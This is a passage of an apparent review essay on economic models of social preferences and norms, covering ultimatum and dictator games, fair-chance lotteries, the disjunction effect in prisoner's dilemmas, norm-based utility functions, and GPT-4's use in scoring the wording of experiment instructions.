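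This suggests that moral views influence rejections, but Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, found little sign that a general wish to do the right thing explains them. Of the people he asked, 92% said that the right offer is half, and 72% said that it is right for responders to demand half. He then had 575 people play both roles in an ultimatum game over 10 cents. Between the two roles, they played a trade-off game whose wording favoured either the equal division or the larger total.

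The analysis assumes three types of people. Inequity-averse people choose the equal division whatever the wording, selfish people choose the larger total because it pays them more, and moral people choose whichever option the experimenter calls nice.

| Option called nice | Option chosen | Types who choose it | Average offer | Average smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger total | Larger total | Selfish and moral | 44% | 34% |
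| Larger total | Equal division | Inequity-averse | 50% | 38% |
| Equal division | Larger total | Selfish | 48% | 35% |
| Equal division | Equal division | Inequity-averse and moral | 46% | 41% |

Selfish people offer 48% on average, and the group that also contains moral people averages 44%, so moral people must average less than 44%. Capraro concludes that high offers come from inequity aversion and, to a lesser extent, self-interest. He uses the same reasoning to conclude that inequity aversion drives responders' demands and that moral people demand about as much as selfish people.

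The differences are too small to support the conclusion about demands. Comparing the two groups who chose the larger total implies that moral people demand less than 34%, but comparing the two who chose the equal division implies that they demand more than 41%. These cannot both be true, so either the averages are too noisy or the three types omit some people, such as those who choose the larger total because they care about the others. It is also strange that people who want to do the right thing would offer less than selfish people, when nearly everybody thinks that offering half is right.

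In the data, people who followed the label were not noticeably more generous as proposers or more demanding as responders. Capraro allows that some wordings may still make people think of the ultimatum game in moral terms and act accordingly, as Eriksson and colleagues' responders seem to have done. On this view, a moral label can change a choice when people have no strong preference or when the label makes an action sound harmful, but it does not reveal a single moral motive that governs all of a person's choices.

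## Lotteries and uncertainty about the other player's move

If two people want a prize that cannot be divided, such as a ticket, the most anyone can do for equality is to give each an equal chance of getting it. Social preference models rank final payoffs, so applying them here also requires a rule for ranking lotteries.

The usual rule is expected utility, where a person multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. This rule implies independence. If you prefer division A to division B, you should also prefer a coin flip between A and some other division C to a coin flip between B and C, because C is equally likely in both lotteries and should not affect your choice.

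If a coin flip between two divisions is valued at the average of their utilities, it can't be worth more than the better division. Suppose someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's model finds a prize worth $20 that cannot be divided. Keeping it has a utility of 20 − 12 = 8, giving it away has a utility of 0 − 20 = −20, and flipping a coin to decide who gets it has the average utility, −6. The same person would share $20 in cash equally, because $10 each has a utility of 10, but would not give the other person even a small chance of the prize, because each percentage point of chance passed on lowers utility by 0.28.

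### The argument for flipping a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a planner who can give one indivisible good to either of two people and does not mind which of them gets it. Under expected utility, the planner must then also be indifferent between giving it to either person and flipping a coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both people a chance.

Mark Machina later retold the story with a mother who has one treat and two children. She flips a coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she preferred a coin flip to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to flip again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Her preferences make sense to most people, but they depend on a risk that is already over as well as on who gets the treat.

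Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to choose between receiving one euro, donating one euro to the Red Cross, and a lottery with an even chance of each. Fifteen chose the lottery. Under expected utility, only someone indifferent between the euro and the donation would do that. With so little at stake, some of the 15 may well have been nearly indifferent, and others may have wanted to avoid deciding.

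In other experiments, dictators divided the probability of winning a prize, and many chose equal chances. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) compared ordinary dictator games with versions in which payoffs were risky. Dictators who gave more in the ordinary game were more likely to equalise chances, but dictators generally gave less when the recipient faced risk. The researchers concluded that neither a concern for equal chances nor a concern for equal results could explain the choices alone.

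Responders also care about fair chances. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) ran ultimatum games in which the proposer could make either a lopsided offer or a fairer one. Responders reacted similarly to the lopsided offer whether the fairer alternative was an equal division or a lottery with equal chances.

### Fair chances and fair results

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, showed that the conflict with expected utility is general. It affects the models of Fehr and Schmidt, Ockenfels and Bolton, Charness and Rabin, Cox and Sadiraj, and Andreoni and Miller, none of which includes an explicit rule for ranking lotteries.

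The argument requires only a very weak concern for fair chances. Someone might refuse to make a sacrifice for another person when the outcome is certain, but make it when the other side of a coin flip would strongly favour them. For example, you might prefer $5 each to $4 for you and $10 for the other person. Now suppose a coin flip gives you $20 and the other person nothing on heads, and your choice applies only on tails. You might then choose $4 and $10 to make up for your advantage on heads. Independence forbids this, because the heads outcome is the same whatever you choose. It also forbids taking advantage of someone on tails because heads would be unfair to you.

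An alternative is to apply the social preference to each person's average payoff. For a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, $5 each is worth 5, and the division of $4 and $10 is worth 1. With the coin flip, if the person chooses the equal division on tails, the average payoffs are $12.50 and $2.50, which is worth 10. If the person makes the sacrifice, the averages are $12 and $5, which is worth 10.25. This person refuses the sacrifice when the result is certain but makes it under the coin flip.

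Averaging the payoffs makes the coin attractive for the $20 prize as well, but this method has a different problem. The table shows the utilities for the person with α = 1 and β = 0.6.

| Choice | Average of the utilities | Utility of the average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prize | 8 | 8 |
| Coin decides which person gets $20 | −6 | 10 |
| Coin decides whether both get $20 or neither does | 10 | 10 |

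Someone who judges only average payoffs is indifferent between the last two lotteries, although one always leaves somebody $20 behind and the other never does. They are also indifferent between $10 each for certain and a 50-50 gamble that gives both people $20 or nothing, so they cannot be risk-averse.

Fudenberg and Levine proved that the problem of ignoring unequal results extends beyond this formula to anyone whose attitude to risks with their own money does not depend on whether they win when the other person wins. Suppose you would rather you and the other person both win than have exactly one of you win. If the other person wins on heads, you want to win on heads too. If your attitude to your own risks ignores the other person's luck, you must still want to win on heads when the other person wins on tails. But then exactly one of you wins, which you like less. You can avoid this contradiction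 only by caring whether the coin lands heads or tails for its own sake.

People can care about both the chances and the results that each person gets, but then their preferences violate the independence axiom, and their attitude to their own risks depends on what happens to others.

### Saito's model

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combined the last two columns of the table. In his model, a lottery is worth

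δ × (utility of the average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (average of the utilities),

where the utility is Fehr and Schmidt's. Here δ is the weight on fair chances, not the δ in Charness and Rabin's formula. At δ = 0 only the final results matter, and at δ = 1 only the chances do. When nothing is uncertain, the formula reduces to Fehr and Schmidt's.

Saito derived the formula from a few conditions on choice. One is independence, limited to cases where C gives everybody the same amount. Mixing in an equal division cannot change who is ahead on average, so it gives no reason to reverse a preference. Another is that a person likes one lottery at least as much as a second if its average payoffs and its final results are both at least as good.

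Flipping a coin for the $20 prize is worth 10δ − 6(1 − δ) to a person with α = 1 and β = 0.6. Keeping the prize is worth 8, so this person flips the coin only if δ is at least 0.875. With α = 4, δ must be at least about 0.96, because losing the flip lowers utility much more. People with β below 1/2 never flip the coin, whatever their δ. In the 1999 distribution, 60% of people would therefore keep the prize, and the other 40% would flip the coin only if they cared almost entirely about chances.

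That makes the 1999 values hard to reconcile with a quarter of people choosing the lottery between a euro for themselves and a euro for the Red Cross. But few people envy a charity for receiving a euro, and with α = 0 and β = 0.6 the threshold for δ falls to two thirds, which is more plausible. Saito's formula also predicts that, if α is larger than β, dictators who divide a probability will either keep all of it or share it equally. It therefore has the same difficulty with intermediate gifts as Fehr and Schmidt's model.

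An experimenter can measure δ directly. Suppose you get $10 and a coin flip decides whether the other person gets $20 or nothing. Their average payoff equals yours, so at δ = 1 the lottery is as good as $10 each. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, it is only as good as $2 each at δ = 0, and as good as $6 each at δ = 1/2. An experimenter who knows a person's α and β can therefore calculate their δ from the smallest equal payment they would accept instead of the lottery.

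A preference for fair chances is consistent with invariance, unlike choices that change with the name of an option. Someone with Saito's preferences treats two lotteries alike if they give the same people the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Capraro and colleagues attribute the failures of social preference models to outcome-based utility rather than to expected utility, but a preference for fair chances violates expected utility. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) extends Saito's model to people who randomise deliberately, and shows that, surprisingly, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

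### When the other player's move is unknown

Expected utility theory also restricts how people can consistently behave in a prisoner's dilemma when they do not know the other player's move. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which students played a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student. The same game appeared in three forms, with the other's move unknown, known to be cooperation, or known to be defection. When the move was known, the experimenters had told players that they were randomly chosen for a bonus group that could learn the other's move before choosing.

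Players cooperated on 3% of trials when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the other player's move. Researchers call this the disjunction effect.

If a player would defect knowing that the other player has cooperated, and would also defect knowing that the other has defected, then defecting gives a higher utility in each case. It therefore also gives a higher expected utility, whatever the player believes about the other's move. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It holds for selfish players, payoff-sum maximisers, inequity-averse players and anyone else who maximises the expected value of a utility over payoffs.

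Anyone who cooperates without knowing the other's move must therefore cooperate in at least one of the known cases, so the cooperation rate when the move is unknown can be at most 3% + 16% = 19%. If, as seems likely, everyone who cooperates with a defector also cooperates with a cooperator, the rate must lie between 3% and 16%. The actual rate was 37%, above both limits. On at least 18% of occasions, players cooperated although they would have defected whichever move they had learned about.

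Later results show a weaker effect in the same direction. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists defection rates for seven prisoner's dilemmas from an earlier study. In four of the seven, players cooperated more when they did not know the other player's move than when they knew the other had cooperated or knew the other had defected. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) reports an experiment in which 72 students each played 150 rounds with slightly different payoffs. The students believed they faced a new anonymous opponent in each round, but the opponents did not exist.

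| Cooperation rate | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Seven games, average | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| 2026 experiment | 20% | 30% | 36% |

In the last two rows, the rate for unknown moves is higher than either of the other two rates but well below their sum. Expected-utility maximisers could produce these results if enough of them cooperated only with defectors, though it is hard to see why anyone would. Random mistakes could explain the results only if people make more mistakes when they do not know the other's move.

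### Explanations of the disjunction effect

Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility. A player who doesn't separately consider what happens if the other cooperates and if the other defects may not notice that defecting is better in both cases. They found the same pattern in gambling. After a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, most people accepted a second, identical bet, whether they knew they had won the first or knew they had lost it. When they did not yet know the result, most declined. Nobody else's payoff is at stake in these bets, so concern for others cannot be the whole explanation.

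People may also choose as if their own move affected the other player's. Shafir and Tversky discuss Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects a person to choose. Many people choose as if they could still influence what is in the box. In the running example, a selfish player who thinks this way cooperates if they are more than 71% sure that the other will make the same choice. Once they learn the other's move, their own choice is no longer evidence of it, and they defect. This way of thinking would produce exactly the pattern in the experiments.

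According to Li and Taplin, players who do not know the other's move pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the other player's. This leads them to cooperate, because cooperating is always better for the other player. In effect, this explanation puts a larger weight on others' payoffs under uncertainty, without a clear reason why the weight should be larger.

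Neither reciprocity nor a concern for fair chances explains the effect. A player who returns kindness should cooperate most with somebody who is known to have cooperated. Saito's preferences violate independence, but in a prisoner's dilemma they make the same predictions as Fehr and Schmidt's. A cooperator in the running example ends up either level with the other player or $10 behind. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the cooperator's average payoff is $10.50 and the other player's is $15.50. The $5 difference equals the average of the two possible gaps, 0 and $10. The same holds for a defector, who is never behind. The two parts of Saito's formula are therefore always equal, and δ makes no difference.

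Other researchers have concluded that the results violate the law of total probability, which says that the overall chance of defecting is a weighted average of the chances in the two cases. A weighted average of 97% and 84% cannot be as low as 63%. Some have therefore built models with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which an undecided mental state adds an interference term to the average.

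Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, show that the effect can be explained without abandoning ordinary probability. The defection rate when the other's move is unknown must be a weighted average of the two rates when it is known only if every player is privately certain of the move. If some players are unsure, they form a separate group, whose defection rate can take any value. But Nasu and Maruyama also prove that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between zero and one, so fitting these three is no evidence for it. The model also does not reconcile the effect with expected utility, under which a player who would defect under either certainty should also defect when unsure.

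The 2026 experiment used response times to separate an initial leaning towards cooperation from the strength of the reasons for defecting that build up as a player decides. The initial leaning was weaker when players knew that the other had defected, but about the same whether the other had cooperated or the move was unknown. The reasons for defecting were weaker when the move was unknown than when players knew that the other had cooperated. This is compatible with Shafir and Tversky's explanation, because a player who has not worked through the possibilities has less reason to defect.

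If that explanation is right, simultaneous games make people seem to value each other's payoffs more than they do. Blanco and colleagues found a similar gap. Nearly twice as many of their students contributed to a public good without knowing the other player's choice as cooperated in the corresponding prisoner's dilemma after learning that the other player had cooperated. Part of the gap arises because students could contribute a small amount to the public good but had to cooperate fully or not at all in the prisoner's dilemma.

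## Utility functions that add norms, image or morality

People gave less when they could also take, paid to avoid deciding, and followed labels, even though the payoffs from their options had not changed. Most theorists who have tried to explain this keep a player's own payoff in the utility function and add a term for what other people approve of, what the player thinks is right, how the choice looks to an audience, or what would happen if everybody chose the same way.

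### What other people approve of

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), assume that the utility of an action *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *b* × own payoff + γ × *N*(*a*).

*N*(*a*) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how appropriate people collectively consider the action. Psychologists call a shared view of what one should do an injunctive norm, as opposed to a descriptive norm, which is what people usually do. The formula omits the other player's payoff, so concern for that player can affect the choice only through *N*.

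To measure *N*, Krupka and Weber had 199 people read a description of a dictator game, without playing it, and rate every option from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). The raters earned $5 or $10 extra if their rating of one randomly chosen option matched the most common rating in their session. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinion.

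Roughly half the raters read the giving version of the game, in which the dictator starts with all $10. The others read the taking version, in which both players start with $5 and the same divisions are possible. Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play one version or the other as dictators, and estimated *b* and γ from their choices. Under these estimates, one point on the rating scale is worth about $2.83. The last two columns below give each option's value in dollars, calculated from the estimates.

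| Dictator ends with | Rating when giving | Rating when taking | Value when giving | Value when taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 | 7.73 | 7.45 |
| $9 | −0.64 | −0.83 | 7.19 | 6.65 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 | 6.75 | 6.10 |
| $7 | −0.16 | −0.38 | 6.55 | 5.92 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 6.40 | 5.75 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 7.46 | 7.63 |

For someone with these average weights, keeping everything is best when the alternative is giving, and an equal split is best when the alternative is taking. The middle options lose most when they involve taking, because leaving somebody $2 looks like a small kindness in the giving game but like taking $3 from them in the taking game.

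The statistical model treats choices as partly random, with better options more likely. It predicts that when dictators can take, equal splits rise from 19% to 27% of choices, and divisions that leave the recipient $1 to $4 fall from 48% to 40%. The actual changes were larger, from 15% to 33% and from 46% to 28%. With the same two weights in both games, the model gets the direction of these changes right but understates their size. It also does not explain why nine dictators left the recipient more than half, which costs money and earns a lower rating than the equal split.

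The same method explains much of what happens when dictators can leave the game or take money from the recipient. Raters scored playing the game and keeping all $10 at −0.82, but leaving with $10 while the recipient hears nothing at only −0.07. At the weights above, leaving is worth $9.80 to the dictator, about $2 more than any choice available by staying. In List's game, raters scored doing nothing at −0.75 when dictators could only give, but at −0.26 when they could also take $1. At the weights estimated from List's own data, the higher rating for doing nothing is worth 65 cents to the dictator, which is enough to discourage some of the smaller gifts.

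Krupka and Weber also used the weights from their own experiment to predict behaviour in the other two, and the predicted effects of leaving and taking were in the right direction. The amount people would sacrifice to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate was $5.66 in their experiment, $5.68 in Lazear and colleagues' and $2.67 in List's, where dictators had half as much to give. With weights from the $10 games, the model therefore predicts too much fairness in List's experiment. Krupka and Weber expect that much higher stakes would need different weights.

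Raters do not seem to be simply reporting what they expect people to do, since more than four fifths of them called the equal split very appropriate and far fewer dictators chose it. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave much the same ratings. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match Americans than when trying to match people from home, in line with the known differences in customs.

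The formula cannot predict what people will do in an unfamiliar game, or in a familiar game under a new label, until a group of raters has rated that situation.

### What the player thinks is right

People do not always agree with those around them. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. She knows that most people would approve of the steak, which is also cheaper, and she buys the vegan meal. Capraro and Perc therefore replace the shared norm with a personal one:

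*uᵢ*(*a*) = *vᵢ*(own payoff) + *μᵢ* × *Pᵢ*(*a*),

where *Pᵢ*(*a*) is how right player *i* thinks the action is and *μᵢ* is how much they care about doing what is right. To estimate the average weight, they suggest asking people to rate each action and then using the ratings and the payoffs to predict choices.

The personal version explains rejected offers more naturally. Bicchieri and Chavez found that the offer responders consider fair depends on what else the proposer could have done, and that responders tend to reject offers they consider unfair. A responder who values money one for one rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 when *μᵢ* times the difference in rightness between rejecting and accepting is more than 2. That difference can be large when the proposer could have offered 5 and small when the alternative was to offer nothing.

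There is also some evidence that personal norms matter more when nobody is watching. Schram and Charness told dictators what third parties thought they should do, and the advice made them more generous only when their choices were public. In *Human behaviour through a LENS*, a short review of how wording affects choices, Capraro (2025) reports that Catola and co-authors found personal norms better than social ones at explaining contributions to an anonymous public good. Bašić and Verrina found the same in several games where only one person decides, but when choices were public, injunctive norms seemed to matter about as much as personal ones. Their utility function includes both personal and social norms, which adds a weight to estimate.

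Personal norms are hard to measure reliably. Experimenters can pay raters for matching each other, but they cannot pay people for reporting their own convictions truthfully, because they have nothing to check the answers against. Somebody who intends to keep the money may decide that keeping it is acceptable, in which case the rating follows from the choice and does not explain it. Reminding people of their principles does not reliably improve their behaviour. In an experiment by Morvinski and co-authors, where people could overpay themselves after a task, it seems to have made them more self-serving.

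### Waiting at a red light

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) avoided this problem by measuring how much people care about rules in a task that involves nobody else. Each participant guided a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights. Each light turned red as the figure approached and green again after five seconds. Participants lost money for every second they waited but could walk the figure through red, so their total waiting time measured how much they would pay to follow a rule that served no purpose.

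"Norms Make Preferences Social" (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2016) proposes a utility function that subtracts a penalty from a player's payoff if the player does less than the norm requires. The penalty is larger for people who care more about rules, which the paper measures by how long they waited at red lights in a computer task where waiting lost them money. People who waited longer gave more as dictators, contributed more to a public good, returned more in a trust game and demanded more as responders in an ultimatum game. Waiting did not predict how much people sent in the trust game, and it did not significantly predict ultimatum offers. The result for offers fits the theory fairly well, since a selfish person may also make a decent offer out of fear of rejection.

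This is some of the best evidence for norms because it links generosity and rejection, which inequity aversion explains with two unrelated parameters. But it doesn't rule out Bardsley's suspicion that dictators give because they think the experimenter wants them to. People who stop at a pointless red light on a laboratory screen may well be doing so for the same reason.

In 2020 Kimbrough and Vostroknutov proposed calculating the norm from the game's payoffs instead of asking people to rate outcomes. In their model, an outcome is more appropriate the less total dissatisfaction the players feel when they compare what they got with what they could have got. Not needing ratings is a considerable advantage, but the model always ranks an outcome that is better for everyone as more appropriate. It therefore cannot explain people who tell the truth when a lie would benefit both players, or who choose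 the equal division in a trade-off game because the instructions call it fair.

### Appearing fair

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) assume that dictators want an audience, such as the recipient or the experimenter, to think them fair. A dictator's utility is

*f*(own share, image) + *t* × *g*(own share − 1/2).

The function *g* is highest when the split is equal, and *t* is how much the dictator cares about fairness. The audience cannot see *t*, so it infers *t* from the gift, and the dictator's image depends on that inference.

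This explains why so many people give exactly half, which a smooth dislike of inequality cannot. The dictator from the section on inequity aversion loses *d*²/16 from being *d* dollars ahead. Without an audience, giving $3 out of $10 is best and worth 6, while giving $5 is worth 5. If the audience believes that only people who give half are really fair, and being thought fair is worth $1.20 to this dictator, then giving $5 is worth 6.20. Giving $4.90 saves 10 cents but loses the $1.20, so almost nobody gives slightly less than half. The audience's belief is also roughly correct, because the people who care most about fairness give half.

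Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory with a game in which chance sometimes overrode the dictator and gave the recipient a fixed, very small amount. This made dictators more likely to choose that amount themselves, because the recipient might attribute it to chance. Someone who maximises the expected utility of payoffs would ignore the possibility of being overridden, because their choice matters only when that doesn't happen. Someone who cares about fair chances would, if anything, give more to make up for the risk that the recipient gets very little.

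Image also helps explain why dictators paid to leave a game only if the recipient would otherwise learn of it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier found similar avoidance outside the laboratory. Households that received a flier announcing a fundraiser's visit opened the door less often, and when the flier included a box to decline the visit, small donations fell. The image model explains little about responders or about games where labels change the choice, and Capraro and colleagues see no clear way to extend it beyond games like the dictator game. It also assumes that the equal split is the fair one. Krupka and Weber suggest that their ratings could fill this gap by showing what people consider fair in each situation.

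### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013) turned Kantian morality into a utility function. If *π*(*a*, *b*) is a player's payoff from choosing *a* when the other chooses *b*, the player's utility is

(1 − *k*) × *π*(*a*, *b*) + *k* × *π*(*a*, *a*).

The last term is what the player would get if the other player made the same choice. At *k* = 0 the player is selfish, and at *k* = 1 they choose whatever would be best if both chose it. In the running example, the utilities are:

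| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 14 | 7 + 7*k* |
| **Defect** | 17 − 7*k* | 10 |

Cooperating is better in both columns if *k* is at least 3/7. A selfish player who thought the other would copy them with probability *k* would make the same choice, but the Kantian knows that the other player won't copy them. Team reasoning also recommends cooperation here, but a Kantian with *k* below 1 weighs the ideal against what the other player is likely to do.

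The threshold is the same as for the weight *w* in the linear utility, and the Kantian model also predicts no conditional cooperation in this game. It does predict it in some others, such as one with payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 180, where a player cooperates with a cooperator if *k* is at least 0.5 but with a defector only if *k* is at least 0.69.

The model does badly when only one person decides. If two people are equally likely to be the dictator with $10, and both would give the same amount, each receives $5 on average, whatever that amount is. The Kantian term is therefore the same for every gift, and because the dictator's own payoff is highest when they give nothing, the model predicts no giving. For similar reasons, it gives a responder no reason to reject money.

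Capraro and colleagues class this utility as outcome-based if *π* is money. It does not strictly meet the definition in the first section, because the value of exploiting a cooperator depends on the payoff from mutual defection. But the utility depends only on the payoff table, so on its own it cannot explain why people respond to labels. It might explain some effects of a game's name if people have a lower *k* in games presented as markets than in games presented as partnerships.

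Unlike the norm models, the theory includes a reason for people to have such preferences. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours a *k* equal to how much more likely people are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. If people meet at random, *k* is zero and evolution favours selfishness.

### Comparing the models on the same people

Two teams have each fitted several of these utility functions to the choices of a single group of participants. Miettinen, Kosfeld, Fehr and Weibull (2020) had people play both roles in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and state what they expected of others. Given those expectations, the best model explained about 80% of choices, and some models did clearly worse than others even after adjusting for the number of parameters. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated social preferences and the Kantian term together from choices in social dilemmas.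 Participants differed a great deal, and including the Kantian term improved the fit substantially, so the two motives seem to complement each other.

These comparisons help decide between preferences over payoffs and Kantian morality, but neither team tested whether names or descriptions change behaviour. Studies that measure norms usually don't measure preferences as well. Fehr and Charness point out that norms belong to groups and preferences to individuals, and that very few studies measure how both affect behaviour. They name Carpenter and Robbett (2022) as an exception.

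### Preferences over descriptions

The most general repair defines utility over descriptions of what happens. In the language-based games of Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), discussed in the survey by Capraro and colleagues, a situation is a complete set of statements in some language, and a player's utility depends on which statements are true. The statements can cover what the players do, what they believe, and how someone has described the options. If the language can describe only the players' actions, the result is an ordinary game.

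Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each also loses 6 by defecting if the other was sure they would defect, because neither wants to confirm a low opinion of themselves. If Bob is sure that Alice will defect, she prefers to cooperate. Otherwise, she prefers to defect. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because whenever Bob's expectation is correct, Alice prefers to act differently. The lack of a guaranteed equilibrium is a serious drawback for a theory meant to predict behaviour in games.

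Such a framework can accommodate every failure in the earlier sections, because it allows any description to have any utility. To make predictions, it needs a way to get from the words to the utilities. Economists first hoped to use sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is. In *Human behaviour through a LENS*, Capraro compares scores from SentiWordNet, an older tool of this kind, with ratings by 567 Americans of words used to describe dictators' options:

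| Word | SentiWordNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| donate | 0.625 | 0.355 |
| give | 0 | 0.325 |
| boost | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| take | 0 | −0.315 |
| demand | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| steal | −0.5 | −0.49 |

The tool scores "give" and "take" the same, which makes it useless for the most common comparison in dictator experiments.

Large language models can take the whole set of instructions into account. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles. They gave GPT-4 the exact wording of each set and asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the country of the experiment. GPT-4 then estimated how positively, from 1 to 7, these people would see keeping everything, giving half and giving everything.

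From the three scores, they calculated how much better generosity sounds than selfishness. If giving half scores at least as high as giving everything, the difference is the score for giving half minus the score for keeping everything. Otherwise, it is the average of the two generous scores minus the score for keeping everything. For example, scores of 2 for keeping everything, 6 for giving half and 5.5 for giving everything produce a difference of 4. They ran a regression within each article, so that differences between countries or samples would not distort the result, and then combined the 12 estimates. The scores helped explain how many people gave, beyond what the payoffs explained.

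This is promising because it didn't require recruiting raters, but 12 articles is a small sample. GPT-4's training data may also include some of these published experiments, in which case its scores would partly reflect the known results. Testing it on instructions that nobody has used yet would settle whether this happened.

A language model can also predict choices directly, without a utility function. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) reports a test on 108 sets of instructions from 12 countries, in which GPT-4 estimated how many of 1,000 people would make each choice. It reproduced the main groups of dictators (those who keep everything, split evenly or give everything away) but overestimated how many give everything away. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect forecast would not show which motives lie behind the choices.

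In Capraro's own model, LENS, linguistic content triggers emotions and suggests norms, which together shape a person's strategy. He describes the model as qualitative and leaves the utility function to future work. In *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable* (2026), he argues that language models let economists measure wording, which removes an old reason for ignoring it. The GPT-4 scores support him on the dictator game, but there is much less evidence for other games.

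### Can norms explain anything at all?

Fehr and Schmidt raised the main objection to norm-based theories in their 2009 reply to Binmore and Shaked, who had suggested that people bring social norms into the laboratory and that the framing of the experiment triggers one of them. Responders get a moderate share in the ultimatum game and nearly everything when proposers compete. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium in either game, so a theorist can explain each result with a different norm, and could have done the same if the results had been reversed. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that "a theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing." Inequity aversion, by contrast, predicts that competing proposers will give the responder everything, and an experiment could have contradicted that prediction.

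The objection is correct about norms that a theorist names after seeing the results. It is much weaker against Krupka and Weber's design, because the norm came from other people's ratings. Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict that, in the game with taking, more dictators would split equally and, among those who left the recipient less than half, more would keep everything. Either prediction could have failed, but equal splits more than doubled, and among dictators who left less than half, the share keeping everything rose from 40% to 52%. The experiments by List and by Lazear and colleagues are a slightly easier test, because Krupka and Weber already knew those results when they collected the ratings, though they could not choose the ratings to fit them.

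Another part of the objection is that a theorist who can choose how much each person cares about norms can fit almost anything. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov address this by setting that quantity from the person's waiting times at the traffic lights, before the person plays.

Neither design explains where the norms come from. The ratings show that raters judge inaction less harshly when the dictator could have taken a dollar, but not why, so a researcher could not use them to predict the effect of a new option or label. Inequity aversion does make a prediction in such cases without new ratings, although it is often wrong.

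A theory of norms must also make predictions that could prove false. Capraro reports experiments in which reminding people of social or personal norms did not make them more honest, and concludes that the influence of norms may depend heavily on context. That may be true, but unless researchers can say beforehand which contexts matter, they can explain any result afterwards, which is the freedom Fehr and Schmidt objected to.
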